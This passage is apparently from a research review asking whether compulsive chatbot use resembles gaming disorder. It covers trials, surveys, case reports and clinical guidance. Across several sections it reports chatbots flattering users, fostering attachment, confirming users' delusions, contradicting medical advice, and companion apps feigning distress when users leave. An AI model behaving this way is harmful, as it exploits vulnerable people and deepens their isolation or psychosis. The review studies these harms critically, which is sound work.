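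Most of these heavy users rarely or never showed any given sign of emotional involvement. In the top tenth the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people in more than half of all conversations. Over three months most people's emotional use stayed level or fell, while a small group's rose. An average over all users would therefore not show the people most likely to come to harm. But the classifiers measure what people write, and an affectionate message is not in itself a symptom. The researchers also could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives caused the increases.

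### Attachment and emotional reliance

The best experiment on emotional reliance varied how warm the chatbot was. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) directly altered the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model, to make five versions ranging from cold and formal to relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

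People initially rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session this difference had shrunk to 4 points, while the difference in attachment had grown. People with warm versions were 6 points sadder than people with cold ones when conversations ended, and almost 6 points keener to seek AI companionship in future. Moderately warm versions had the largest effects, and Kirk and colleagues estimated that typical models released in 2025 were not far from that level.

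Warmth had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health. People who discussed personal matters ended with marginally worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. The experiment shows that design can create attachment, but it does not show that a month of use does much harm.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less, a pattern that researchers associate with addiction. The pattern was also common among people who used cold versions of the chatbot, so 23% is not a rate of addiction. Warmth added about four cases per 100 people, and warmth combined with emotional topics added about nine. The sadness behind the pattern may have been mild, and it rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot.

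Vasiliu describes a study of posts on a Reddit forum in which users of Replika, a companion app, expressed grief, anger and distress after the company removed erotic role play. Many had turned to their companions because of loneliness or trauma. Vasiliu compares the reactions to withdrawal, but people also grieve for relationships that were good for them, and some of the anger may have come from customers who had lost a feature they valued.

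Other Replika users reported similar feelings of loss when the company changed or ended the relationship, according to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026). Their posts are good evidence that emotional reliance exists, since distress at losing a chatbot is part of what the term means, but poor evidence of how common it is, because the most upset users are the most likely to post. The posts also show that removing a feature can hurt attached users, so abrupt removal is a risky remedy.

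One case that Vasiliu reports comes closer to a disorder. A 50-year-old man with a history of depression had ChatGPT play five virtual lovers, all based on an idol he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. As with gaming, that harm matters more than the time he spent. With his psychiatrist's agreement, he replaced the lovers with two sisterly characters and dropped romantic themes. He kept using the chatbot and improved over the next ten days.

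### Effects on other relationships

A flattering chatbot can make people less satisfied with their real social contact. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a control group used none. People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 for those who used the neutral one, but they spent no less time with others. The difference is small, but it appeared after only three weeks, with a chatbot that kept no memory of earlier sessions.

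The researchers attributed part of the effect to how well people felt understood by the chatbot compared with other humans. People who used the neutral chatbot felt better understood by humans by 0.56 points, but the gap was only 0.13 for those who used the sycophantic one. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, so users' preferences are a poor protection against this harm.

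The longest study, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), followed users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional and other characters. It surveyed 1,182 people and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were still deeply engaged had lower well-being and spent less time with others in person. But this later engagement was measured in the same survey as well-being, so either could have come first. Engagement at the start did not directly predict well-being a year later. The 63% who dropped out may also have differed from those who stayed.

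The strongest evidence on loneliness comes from an experiment in which people gave up AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI for either 14 days or one day, and blocked their access to more than thirty AI assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, enough to move an average person from the 50th to about the 46th percentile for loneliness. The 14-day group also saw more people face to face and worked about as much as before, but their mood and wider well-being did not change.

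The difference in loneliness remained two weeks later among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. But participants knew which group they were in, and giving up AI for two weeks may have prompted some of them to make plans with friends. Zhao and colleagues also accepted only people willing to stop using AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the most dependent users.

The result is surprising because 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some said that when they went without it, they asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help. If AI makes people lonelier by replacing small exchanges like these, the harm does not fit any of the four kinds well. The users are not attached to the chatbot and have not lost control of their use, so a diagnosis would not help them.

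### Evidence of benefit

Chatbots also help some people. Zhang and colleagues cite studies in which AI companions reduced loneliness, gave emotional support and helped people feel heard. In the British trial, talking to warm chatbots improved people's mood more than talking to cold ones, though the benefit faded over the month. Nagata and colleagues' review of adolescents and AI cites a study of young adults in which using AI for learning was associated with less depression, anxiety and loneliness, while using it for emotional support was associated with more depression and anxiety. Both findings are correlations, and people who are already distressed have more reason to seek support.

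Trials lasting several weeks have found less benefit. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. This is some evidence against the view that companions are unusually addictive, though it doesn't show that they are harmless.

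The same person can also both benefit from a chatbot and depend on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* cites research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely but scored higher on problematic use. A loneliness score cannot show whether such a person has been harmed, because that depends on what else is happening in their life.

### Compulsive use and the "AI addiction" surveys

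Surveys of compulsive use produce much more alarming figures than the trials. Vasiliu cites a study of Chinese adolescents, averaging about 13 years old, in which 17.14% were dependent on AI at first and 24.19% a semester later. *Generative AI dependency* (Revesai, 2025) found addictive patterns in 32.7% of 248 university students in Zimbabwe. If these were rates of illness, AI addiction would be several times as common as gaming disorder is in most careful estimates.

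The questionnaires explain much of this. Researchers often base them on questions about other technologies. In *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?*, Isbulan, Ergene and Demirhan (2026) drew on scales for internet, smartphone and gaming addiction and added their own items. They reduced 36 statements to 18, covering how central AI is to a student's life, dependence on it, its use to improve mood, and harm to daily life. One statement that passed expert review was "Life would feel unbearable without GAI [generative AI] tools in my daily routine". Daily users scored higher on all four themes than less frequent users, which would be expected whether the questionnaire measures addiction or only how much people use AI.

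For *Artificial intelligence addiction among university students in China*, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) set out to study frequent AI users. They adapted two internet addiction tests and gave the adapted questions to 241 students. They then used cut-offs in the total score to sort the students into normal use and mild, moderate or severe risk. They chose the word "risk" because they were not making diagnoses, but journalists could easily describe the students in the risk groups as addicts.

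A total score can also classify a contented user as addicted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a scale has 20 statements, each scored from 1 to 5, and a cut-off of 60. A student who uses AI for all her coursework agrees (4 points) with ten statements about frequent use and reliance, and disagrees (2 points) with ten about distress, lost control and harm. She scores 60 and counts as addicted, though she reported no problems. A definition like ICD-11's for gaming disorder would exclude her, just as stricter scoring excluded most of the Spanish teenagers counted as problem internet users under looser scoring.

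Some scales measure things that have little to do with addiction. The AI dependence scale in *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* covers insecurity without AI and a need for its reassurance, but also competitive pressure and fear of being replaced by AI. The paper states that the scale does not measure technology addiction in the narrow clinical sense. A student who fears that AI will take her job could score highly without using AI much.

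Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* and found the same confusion across the field. Researchers used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably, and one group that claimed to study problematic use studied plagiarism and cheating instead. Almost all of the studies were surveys, and 20 of the 37 recruited participants from universities, where heavy use of AI for work is normal.

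Critics argue that these studies have not shown an addiction. Addiction researchers question the term in *The role of artificial intelligence in general, and large language models specifically*. Isbulan and colleagues, who developed an addiction scale, cite a review that concluded that the evidence for "ChatGPT addiction" does not consistently meet the criteria for addiction. Vasiliu does not call problematic chatbot use an established disorder either, noting that the evidence mostly comes from one-off surveys and lacks clinical confirmation. A high score is a reason to interview someone, but most of these surveys did not include interviews.

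It is also unclear whether AI dependence harms mental health or poor mental health leads to dependence. Nagata and colleagues report that among Chinese adolescents, apparently in the study that produced the 17.14% and 24.19% figures, anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. This fits the view that distressed teenagers turn to AI for escape and company. AI could still make things worse for some of them, since an average over thousands of pupils could miss a small group.

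Some people do have trouble stopping, although the critics are right about the percentages. Revesai recorded compulsive checking, failed attempts to cut down, and continued use despite harm to students' work, all of which are closer to symptoms than heavy use is. In interview studies that Nagata and colleagues cite, young people described relapse, lost sleep and distress when they tried to stop. These accounts justify clinical research, but they cannot show how many people are affected or whether the condition lasts.

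### Delusions and crises

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), dated 27 October, estimates the share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of serious trouble in a given week. These are the only estimates here that cover a whole chatbot service. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025), so even tiny percentages represent large numbers of people.

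| Sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The three groups overlap, so adding them together would count some people more than once.

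To find these conversations, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the warning signs, which mental health experts reviewed. It then used a detection system based on these guides to estimate how often the signs appeared in real use. Nobody diagnosed the users. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases. As with gaming questionnaires, a detector for something this rare can flag more healthy people than ill ones. OpenAI gave no error rates and warned that the estimates might change substantially as its methods improved.

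Even perfect detection would not show that ChatGPT caused any of these conditions. Psychosis and suicidal thoughts were common long before chatbots, and some people tell ChatGPT things they cannot tell a relative. The figures show how many people may be at risk when a chatbot answers badly. OpenAI reported at the same time that a GPT-5 update had led to 65 to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's own standards, which means ChatGPT had been giving such replies to people in distress.

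The evidence that chatbots contribute to delusions comes mostly from individual cases. A review that Nagata and colleagues cite describes how a chatbot might set off new symptoms, strengthen early ones, help develop a harmful story, or become the subject of the delusion, as when someone believes it is sentient. These roles are plausible, especially for a sycophantic chatbot, but a case report cannot show what would have happened without the chatbot.

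Nagata and colleagues also cite a survey of 1,003 young adults. Those at higher risk of psychosis had more than twice the odds of using AI intensively, and their conversations with it were more likely to involve paranoid, grandiose or conspiratorial ideas they already had. This could mean that AI worsens such ideas or that people prone to them use it more. The cases, some of which have led to lawsuits over deaths, are serious enough to justify precautions, but they are a poor basis for a new diagnosis because doctors can already diagnose psychosis whether or not a chatbot was involved.

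### Loss of skills

Loss of skills is easier to test, because researchers can take the AI away and see what people can still do. Dagnino and colleagues report converging evidence that people who rely on AI for thinking perform worse when it is unavailable. They also cite research in which students with AI tools solved more problems correctly but understood the concepts less well, so marks for work done with AI could rise even if students learn less.

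An MIT Media Lab experiment on essay writing had similar results. According to Vasiliu, people who wrote with ChatGPT had lower brain connectivity while writing than people who used a search engine or only their own knowledge. They also remembered less of what they had written and felt less like its authors. Some signs of reduced engagement remained after they stopped using AI.

Lower brain connectivity is not brain damage. The poorer recall is more informative, although someone who writes less of an essay will naturally remember less of it. Neither result shows how long the effect lasts or whether people recover with practice. Most of the studies in Dagnino and colleagues' review were surveys, and their findings may partly reflect that students who find writing hard have more reason to rely on AI.

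People may regain some confidence without AI. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, people who took a 14-day break from AI felt more competent and more in control of their lives two weeks after it ended than people who took a one-day break. The researchers did not test their skills.

Students can lose skills without any compulsion or emotional attachment. Someone who lets ChatGPT write every essay may be sensibly saving time, and may discover the loss only in an exam. Schools can address this by changing what they ask students to do without AI, and it does not need medical treatment.

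## Could a clinician diagnose compulsive chatbot use today?

A doctor using ICD-11 could record compulsive chatbot use as an addictive behaviour, but only under the residual category, 6C5Y, which has no criteria of its own. The research doesn't yet support using that code routinely. Many heavy users have no disorder, and for most patients it is better to record a condition that ICD-11 already describes, such as depression, and mention the chatbot use in the notes.

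### What a doctor can write down

The residual category suits a patient whose main problem is chatbot use. Fineberg and colleagues write that online behaviours with no diagnosis of their own can "conditionally" go under this code or under the unspecified category, 6C5Z. Their examples don't include chatbots, but nothing in the entry excludes them.

An existing diagnosis is the better choice when chatbot use has become part of another illness. In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, describes a man in treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and anxiety who stops going to a support group that had helped him. He now spends several hours a night with a chatbot that, he says, "understands me better than anyone". Many people with OCD seek reassurance, which calms them briefly but strengthens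 the habit of seeking it, and a chatbot will reassure them as often as they ask. This man's diagnosis is still OCD, but the chatbot belongs in his notes because it may be making the OCD worse and has replaced the support group.

Someone who talks to a companion chatbot every evening, sleeps well and still sees friends has no disorder. Patients whose use looks risky but hasn't yet done much damage are harder to classify. A doctor could record hazardous gaming for a gamer like this, but ICD-11 has no equivalent for chatbots, so the doctor can only describe the risk in the notes.

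### Three tests for the residual category

Fifteen addiction researchers proposed a way to decide what belongs in the residual category: Brand, Rumpf and colleagues, in *Which conditions should be considered as disorders* (2020). Several of them had served on WHO expert groups, but the proposal is their own. They start from the definition of gaming disorder, with the new activity in place of gaming. They then ask whether research on the behaviour in general passes three tests:

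1. **Clinical relevance.** Several studies, including some of people seeking treatment, show that the behaviour impairs daily life. The harm has to come from this behaviour and not from another mental disorder.
2. **Fit with addiction theory.** Theories of addiction explain the behaviour better than other theories do. Otherwise it may be an impulse control disorder or a form of OCD.
3. **Evidence on mechanisms.** Studies by different research groups, using different methods, find the same processes at work as in other addictions, such as craving or weak inhibition. A few studies with a new questionnaire are not enough.

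Brand and colleagues thought that pornography use and compulsive shopping passed the tests. They included pornography use only for patients with no other compulsive sexual behaviour, since ICD-11 already has a diagnosis for that. For shopping, they relied on patients' debts and damaged relationships, experiments, and a single brain-imaging study, so passing the third test doesn't require much neuroscience.

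The evidence for social network use was weaker. Researchers had documented less impairment, and most had surveyed people who were easy to recruit and used a questionnaire score to decide who had a problem. Brand and colleagues still allowed a doctor to use the code for a patient whose poorly controlled social network use was the main source of suffering and impairment. This exception matters for chatbots because it separates what a doctor may record about one patient from what researchers can say about the behaviour in general.

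### How chatbots do on the tests

OECD's *First Case of AI Addiction Treated in Venice* (2026) reports that the city's public addiction service treated a 20-year-old woman for chatbot dependence that had left her socially isolated, the first such case reported in Italy. The report is an AI-generated entry in an incident database and is far too short to show what other problems she may have had. Vasiliu also describes a survey of 2,602 ChatGPT users in Vietnam, in which compulsive users reported more anxiety, burnout and disturbed sleep.

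Single cases and surveys don't meet the first test, which requires studies of people in treatment. It is also unclear whether the chatbot causes the harm. In the Chinese study, adolescents' anxiety and depression came before their AI dependence, and the wish to escape bad feelings and the wish for company linked the two. Using AI for entertainment or to get things done did not. A doctor who recorded only the addiction in a teenager who fits this pattern would miss the problem that came first.

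Addiction theory can be made to fit chatbots. Vasiliu reports a hypothesis that four features might act on the brain's reward system much as gambling does: replies that vary unpredictably, instant replies, notifications and constant agreement. But this hypothesis came from a literature review, not from measurements of chatbot users. In a survey of 364 users, people who were emotionally attached to a chatbot scored higher on technology addiction, while people who were attached to it because it was useful did not. A theory of relationships would predict that at least as well as a theory of addiction. The second test is which theory explains the behaviour better, and present evidence doesn't settle that.

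Chatbots clearly fail only the third test. Most of the evidence comes from new questionnaires, and Dagnino and colleagues found that many of these do not measure what researchers say they measure. Of the 37 studies they reviewed, 16 started from an idea of addiction or compulsive use, but only seven of those used questions that the reviewers classed as measuring it. One scale mixed difficulty in stopping with statements such as "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend". Another study borrowed seven questions from a scale for fast-food addiction. Most of the scales also copied their criteria from other behavioural addictions. If a questionnaire includes questions about tolerance and withdrawal because gambling questionnaires do, high scores cannot show that chatbot use works like gambling.

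The British trial of warm and cold chatbots provides a little experimental evidence, because it found people wanting a chatbot more while liking it less, as one leading theory of addiction predicts. But one trial cannot meet a test that requires evidence from several research groups and methods. The MIT brain recordings don't help, because they were made while people wrote essays, not while they craved a chatbot.

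Research on compulsive chatbot use is therefore less developed than research on social networks was in 2020, when there were already brain scans, laboratory experiments and first results from patients. A doctor could still extend Brand and colleagues' exception to a patient whose chatbot use is clearly the main cause of serious impairment. That would be a reasonable use of the code, provided nobody treated it as evidence that "AI addiction" is an established illness.

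### The man with five virtual lovers

The most detailed published case is also a good test of the gaming definition. *ChatGPT Addiction* (Lin, 2024), published in the *Taiwanese Journal of Psychiatry* and summarised by Vasiliu, describes the 50-year-old man whose sleep and work suffered while ChatGPT played five virtual lovers modelled on an idol. He had a history of depression but none of addiction. He kept adding details to the characters through daily role play, and reported rumination and considerable stress.

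| Requirement for gaming disorder, applied to the chatbot | The case | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Impaired control | The role play grew, but Vasiliu mentions no failed attempt to stop, and he changed it quickly once he had a plan | Doubtful |
| Priority over other interests and activities | Two absorbed hours a day, with effects on sleep and work, but no mention of interests he gave up | Partly |
| Continuation despite harm | He went on while his sleep and work suffered | Probably |
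| Marked distress or significant impairment | Considerable stress, poor sleep and trouble at work | Probably |
| Normally 12 months | Vasiliu gives no duration | Not shown |
| No better explanation | A history of depression, and an infatuation with a real person | Doubtful |

The duration requirement would have been tight in any case. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and the case appeared in July 2024, so he can have used it for at most 20 months. The exception for severe cases would not help, since two hours a day is far less than gaming for days without respite.

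The last requirement is the biggest obstacle. In Vasiliu's account, the man's infatuation with the idol affected his sleep and work, and the chatbot made it worse. Lin calls this "dual parasocial interaction". A parasocial relationship is a one-sided bond with a public figure, and the man had one with the idol and another with the chatbot's copies of her. Lin's term describes an infatuation that a chatbot worsened, but under Brand and colleagues' first test, the harm should come from the chatbot use specifically.

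His recovery fits that reading, since he improved within ten days of dropping the romance, without giving up ChatGPT. If chatbot use itself had been the problem, keeping the chatbot should have made recovery harder. One patient can't settle this, because his mood might have lifted anyway and ten days is too short to show that the improvement lasted. But the psychiatrist helped him without a new diagnosis.

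A doctor who applied the gaming definition strictly would not diagnose a chatbot disorder here. They would probably record depression if the patient was depressed at the time, and otherwise no disorder, and would note the role play in either case. Despite its title, the report is better evidence that romantic role play can harm a vulnerable person than that ChatGPT is addictive.

### Should there be a diagnosis?

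Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who chaired the task force for DSM-IV, an earlier edition of the American diagnostic manual, thinks it is "far too early" for new chatbot diagnoses in either the DSM or the ICD. In *Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Psychiatric Times, 23 September 2025), he argued that chatbots had been widely available for only three years and that there were very few systematic studies of their psychiatric effects. The diagnoses he wanted to delay included chatbot addiction, chatbot-induced psychosis and chatbot-induced eating disorder.

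Frances thinks chatbots can be harmful. In the same article, he compares AI companies with drug cartels and calls chatbot dependence "probably lifelong and difficult to cure". Nobody could know that after three years, and the man with five virtual lovers is slight evidence against it. But his case for waiting doesn't depend on that claim and has held up well. Researchers have since run several large trials of chatbot use, but these recruited ordinary users, not patients. In December 2025 he also opposed work on a DSM-6, according to Psychiatric Times, because he thought adding diagnoses had led to overdiagnosis and taken resources from severely ill people.

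Other researchers are readier to use the language of addiction. Garcia's *Addressing the Mental Health Implications of ChatGPT Dependency* (2024) discussed a "ChatGPT-Dependency Disorder", meaning excessive dependence on ChatGPT for company, decisions and emotional support. However, it placed the disorder among "speculative concerns". A 2025 study in Dagnino and colleagues' review went further, stating that AI dependency "is now being recognized as a specific form of behavioral addiction". Another 2025 study disagreed, arguing that dependence is generally less severe than addiction.

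M. Karen Shen and Dongwook Yoon of the University of British Columbia asked whether AI addiction is one condition or several and distinguished three types, according to PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction*. This complicates the case for a single diagnosis and raises the same difficulty the WHO had with "internet addiction".

Three critics rejected the idea in a 2025 article, arguing that people are not becoming "AIholic". Vasiliu reports that they saw no convincing evidence of impaired control, distress or functional impairment. They also warned against treating ordinary use as illness. One of the three, Joël Billieux, had helped write the tests for the residual category. Their conclusion is right about the surveys but too strong for the individual cases, since the patients in Taiwan and Venice were plainly distressed or impaired, whatever the cause.

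Vasiliu prefers a spectrum. It runs from healthy use through problematic use and dependence to addiction, which has the most severe and persistent symptoms. He offers four provisional features for recognising problematic use:

- loss of control
- functional impairment
- emotional reliance on the chatbot
- continued use despite awareness of the harm

This view fits the evidence best, because it lets a doctor take a patient's difficulties seriously without claiming that a new illness exists. The features are looser than the definition of gaming disorder, since Vasiliu asks for "several" of them and sets no duration. The man with five virtual lovers would probably meet the criteria for impairment, emotional reliance and continued use, though it is doubtful that he had lost control. Emotional reliance also includes using a chatbot to lift one's mood, and the Delphi panel on gaming had rejected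 a similar criterion because healthy players also play to lift their mood. The four features are useful as a list of things to ask about, but using them as a diagnosis would include many people who are merely fond of a chatbot.

### What the professional bodies have said

The WHO and the American Psychiatric Association would each have to approve any new diagnosis in its own manual. In 2026 both began to focus on how companies build and test AI products.

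On 29 January 2026, more than 30 experts met online at a workshop that Delft University of Technology organised with WHO support. They recommended that governments, health systems and industry treat generative AI use as a public mental health concern, according to WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026). They also wanted developers and regulators to monitor long-term effects such as emotional dependence, and one participant called for independent funding to test for them. They did not propose a diagnosis, and their recommendations are not WHO policy. Collecting data first is sensible, since a future diagnosis would need it.

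The American Psychiatric Association surveyed more than 2,000 of its members in the United States and Canada in January 2026. Of these psychiatrists, who would use a new diagnosis, 78% supported age restrictions for chatbots and 86% wanted evidence-based standards for AI mental health apps, according to the association's infographic (2026).

### Asking patients about chatbots

Clinicians could ask patients about chatbots, a more modest step that Frances, the critics of early diagnosis and the researchers who expect a diagnosis could all accept. Saba and Weeks (2026) argued for this in *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how*, published in *JAMA Psychiatry*. They want therapists to ask about AI as they ask about sleep, diet, exercise and alcohol, according to Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026).

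Shaddy Saba suggests that therapists raise the subject without judgement, by mentioning that many people now use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support and asking whether the patient has tried it. The therapist can then ask what helped and what didn't, and offer to explain risks such as the loss of privacy. Tom Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, says people tell chatbots things they are afraid to tell anyone else, including suicidal thoughts, which is a reason to ask directly.

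Curiosity alone isn't enough. Torous's team sent a vignette like the one about the man with OCD to more than 100 clinicians. Most responded with interest, but many did not ask how much he used the chatbot or when. With a group of clinicians from six continents, Torous drew up a more definite set of questions:

- **Dose and pattern:** how often, for how long, and at what time of day or night?
- **Content:** what do you talk about, and do you keep returning to the same topics?
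- **Function:** what do you get from it, and how do you feel afterwards?
- **Substitution:** has it replaced something that used to help, such as friends or group therapy?
- **The chatbot:** which one is it, and would you share a transcript?

The question about substitution is probably the most revealing, because it distinguishes the man who gave up his support group from someone who chats for just as long without giving anything up. A clinician can use the transcript to see whether the chatbot is reinforcing a delusion or the person is only passing the time.

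The list is a guide to care, and it leaves out some of what a doctor would need to use the residual code. It has no question about failed attempts to stop, the usual sign of impaired control. A doctor should also ask when the heavy use began, what harm it has done at work or at home, and whether the low mood or anxiety came first. Without those answers, nobody could check whether a patient meets the requirements that the Taiwanese case left open.

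The next step depends mostly on the underlying condition. A talk at the Psych Congress Elevate meeting in June 2026 advised treating that condition as usual, setting limits on harmful chatbot use, and making a safety plan where necessary, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *AI chatbot risks take center stage* (2026). It also advised recording the patient's exposure to AI, the themes of the conversations and how the symptoms changed. No drug is approved for AI-related conditions. Vasiliu found no tested psychological treatment either, and suggests borrowing from therapies for other behavioural addictions, such as cognitive behavioural therapy.

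In a June 2026 guide, the American Psychological Association similarly advised patients to check a chatbot's answers and to limit their use so that it doesn't crowd out sleep, work or social contact (epocrates, *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health*, 2026). More than three-quarters of the psychologists in the association's survey already had patients who talked about using AI for their mental health. If clinicians record those conversations consistently, they will produce the studies of real patients that the first of Brand and colleagues' tests requires.

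## Where does the comparison with gaming fail?

The gaming diagnosis is a poor guide to the gravest harms linked to chatbots, because delusions and suicidal crises are not addictions. Five other differences weaken the comparison less. From most to least serious, they are that an AI product differs between users and changes from month to month, people use the same chatbot for many purposes, losing an AI companion can cause grief, companies replace models faster than the WHO revises its classification, and some people need AI for work or study. Researchers have made most of these points separately. The ranking is a judgement of how well the WHO's way of defining gaming disorder could handle each difference.

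### Harm without addiction

Gaming disorder normally builds up over about a year, and the harm comes from playing too much. A chatbot can also do harm through what it writes. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a minority of users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks.

Case reports partly confirm how fast this can happen. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after seven days of total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur, and a chatbot had suggested that she had supernatural powers. But the chat log began three months earlier and ran to thousands of messages. She also had a cold and a slight fever, so the chatbot may not have been the main cause. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated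 by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose behaviour deteriorated over one week. The chatbot appeared to confirm his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but drugs had brought on the psychosis.

A doctor who applied the gaming definition would miss both patients, but neither needed it because psychosis already has its own diagnoses. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at a Tennessee medical centre. They found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, 17 of them in a first episode. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three.

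All 28 patients had a diagnosis of a psychotic disorder because the researchers excluded everyone without one, so the study cannot show how many people with milder chatbot-related delusions had no diagnosis. Bergson and colleagues do not discuss gaming, but their study suggests that an addiction code would have added little for these patients. The patients' records had no standard way to note that a chatbot was involved, so the researchers had to search for AI-related words and read the matches by hand.

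Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, give the best reply, arguing that addiction can lead to psychosis. They describe a 30-year-old software developer who turned to a chatbot for comfort in an unhappy marriage. Over about a year her use rose to several hours a day, often late at night. She slept badly, withdrew from people and came to believe that her husband was secretly writing the chatbot's replies. Morrin and colleagues also accept that compulsive use and lost sleep may come before a breakdown. If so, a diagnosis modelled on gaming disorder might catch some people early.

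Her case does look like gaming disorder in its timing and effects, though the report doesn't show that she had tried to stop. Heavy chatbot use can also begin after psychosis. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already had a diagnosis of psychosis when he moved from a few hours of gaming and social media to spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. Treuer and Incze's patient recovered with antipsychotic drugs, sleep, psychotherapy and less time with the chatbot, which is largely how doctors would have treated her without the addiction theory. The reply supports the comparison for some patients, but not for those who develop problems quickly or without heavy use.

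### A product that changes

People who buy the same game get roughly the same product, but people who use the same chatbot may not, because it fits its replies to each user. Hu and colleagues argue that this individual feedback makes AI different from earlier internet technology. Companies also alter chatbots while people are using them. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analysed a Reddit community for people with AI partners and found that 22% of the community's discussions about models mentioned a companion whose personality seemed to drift even within one version. In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (2026), Kelly, Moore and colleagues use the term "zombie AI" for a system that stays available after its personality or responsiveness has changed substantially.

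Updates also affect safety. Morrin and colleagues report that in October 2025 OpenAI published a test of how GPT-5 handled suicide and self-harm in 40-turn conversations. The August version gave fewer acceptable replies as the conversation got longer, while the October version was more stable. A finding about "ChatGPT" may therefore be out of date two months later. This matters more for research than for diagnosis, because a doctor assesses the patient's behaviour, whichever version the patient used.

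The provider of a chatbot also has information that a games publisher usually lacks. A publisher knows how long someone played and what they spent, while OpenAI can search conversations for signs of distress, as its weekly estimates show. A company that can detect distress can reasonably be expected to respond to it, which makes a legal duty easier to justify than it was for games. This inference is limited by a problem with detection. Morrin and colleagues warn that nobody can reliably read a mental state from a transcript, because two people may write similar things in very different states, and the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least.

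Some companion apps also act as if they suffer when a user leaves. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* argues that this exploits people's wish to look after others, so that a user who leaves feels they are losing a comfort and abandoning someone in need. The paper treats this as unique to AI companions, but its own table lists pets as prompting the same wish. The Tamagotchi, a digital pet of the 1990s that died if its owner neglected it, prompted it too.

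The comparison with gaming works well for diagnosis. A defender could point out that online games already have most of these traits, since publishers update them constantly, log every session and eventually shut them down. *A Formal Framework for Critical-Mass Collapse in Online Multiplayer Games* (2026) gives the example of The Crew, which went offline permanently in April 2024. ICD-11 could still use one definition for every game, because the definition describes the player. The comparison is much weaker for regulation, because no ordinary game asks its players every day how they feel and then composes a reply.

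### One tool, many purposes

Like "internet use", "AI use" covers too many activities to be one diagnosis. *The role of artificial intelligence in general, and large language models specifically* describes AI as a general-purpose technology that companies build into phone assistants, online shops, social media and robots. Hu and colleagues explicitly compare AI with the internet, and they separate problems with conversational AI, generative AI and recommendation algorithms. Their third type includes infinite scrolling and autoplay, so a good deal of social media use would count as AI addiction. They measure all three types together, so it is impossible to tell from a student's score which one caused the problem.

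Different AI problems also seem to affect different kinds of people. In Dagnino and colleagues' review, compulsive use was associated with depression, loneliness and social anxiety. Over-reliance on AI for thinking was associated with academic stress and trust in AI, and emotional dependence with loneliness and a fear of being abandoned. A single diagnosis would group a stressed student who relies on AI to think with someone who is emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

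One reply is to narrow the behaviour, as the WHO did with gaming. Companion use may be as specific as gaming, and some evidence suggests it differs from ordinary chatbot use. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a study in which Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a close family member, while ChatGPT users ranked ChatGPT below every human relationship.

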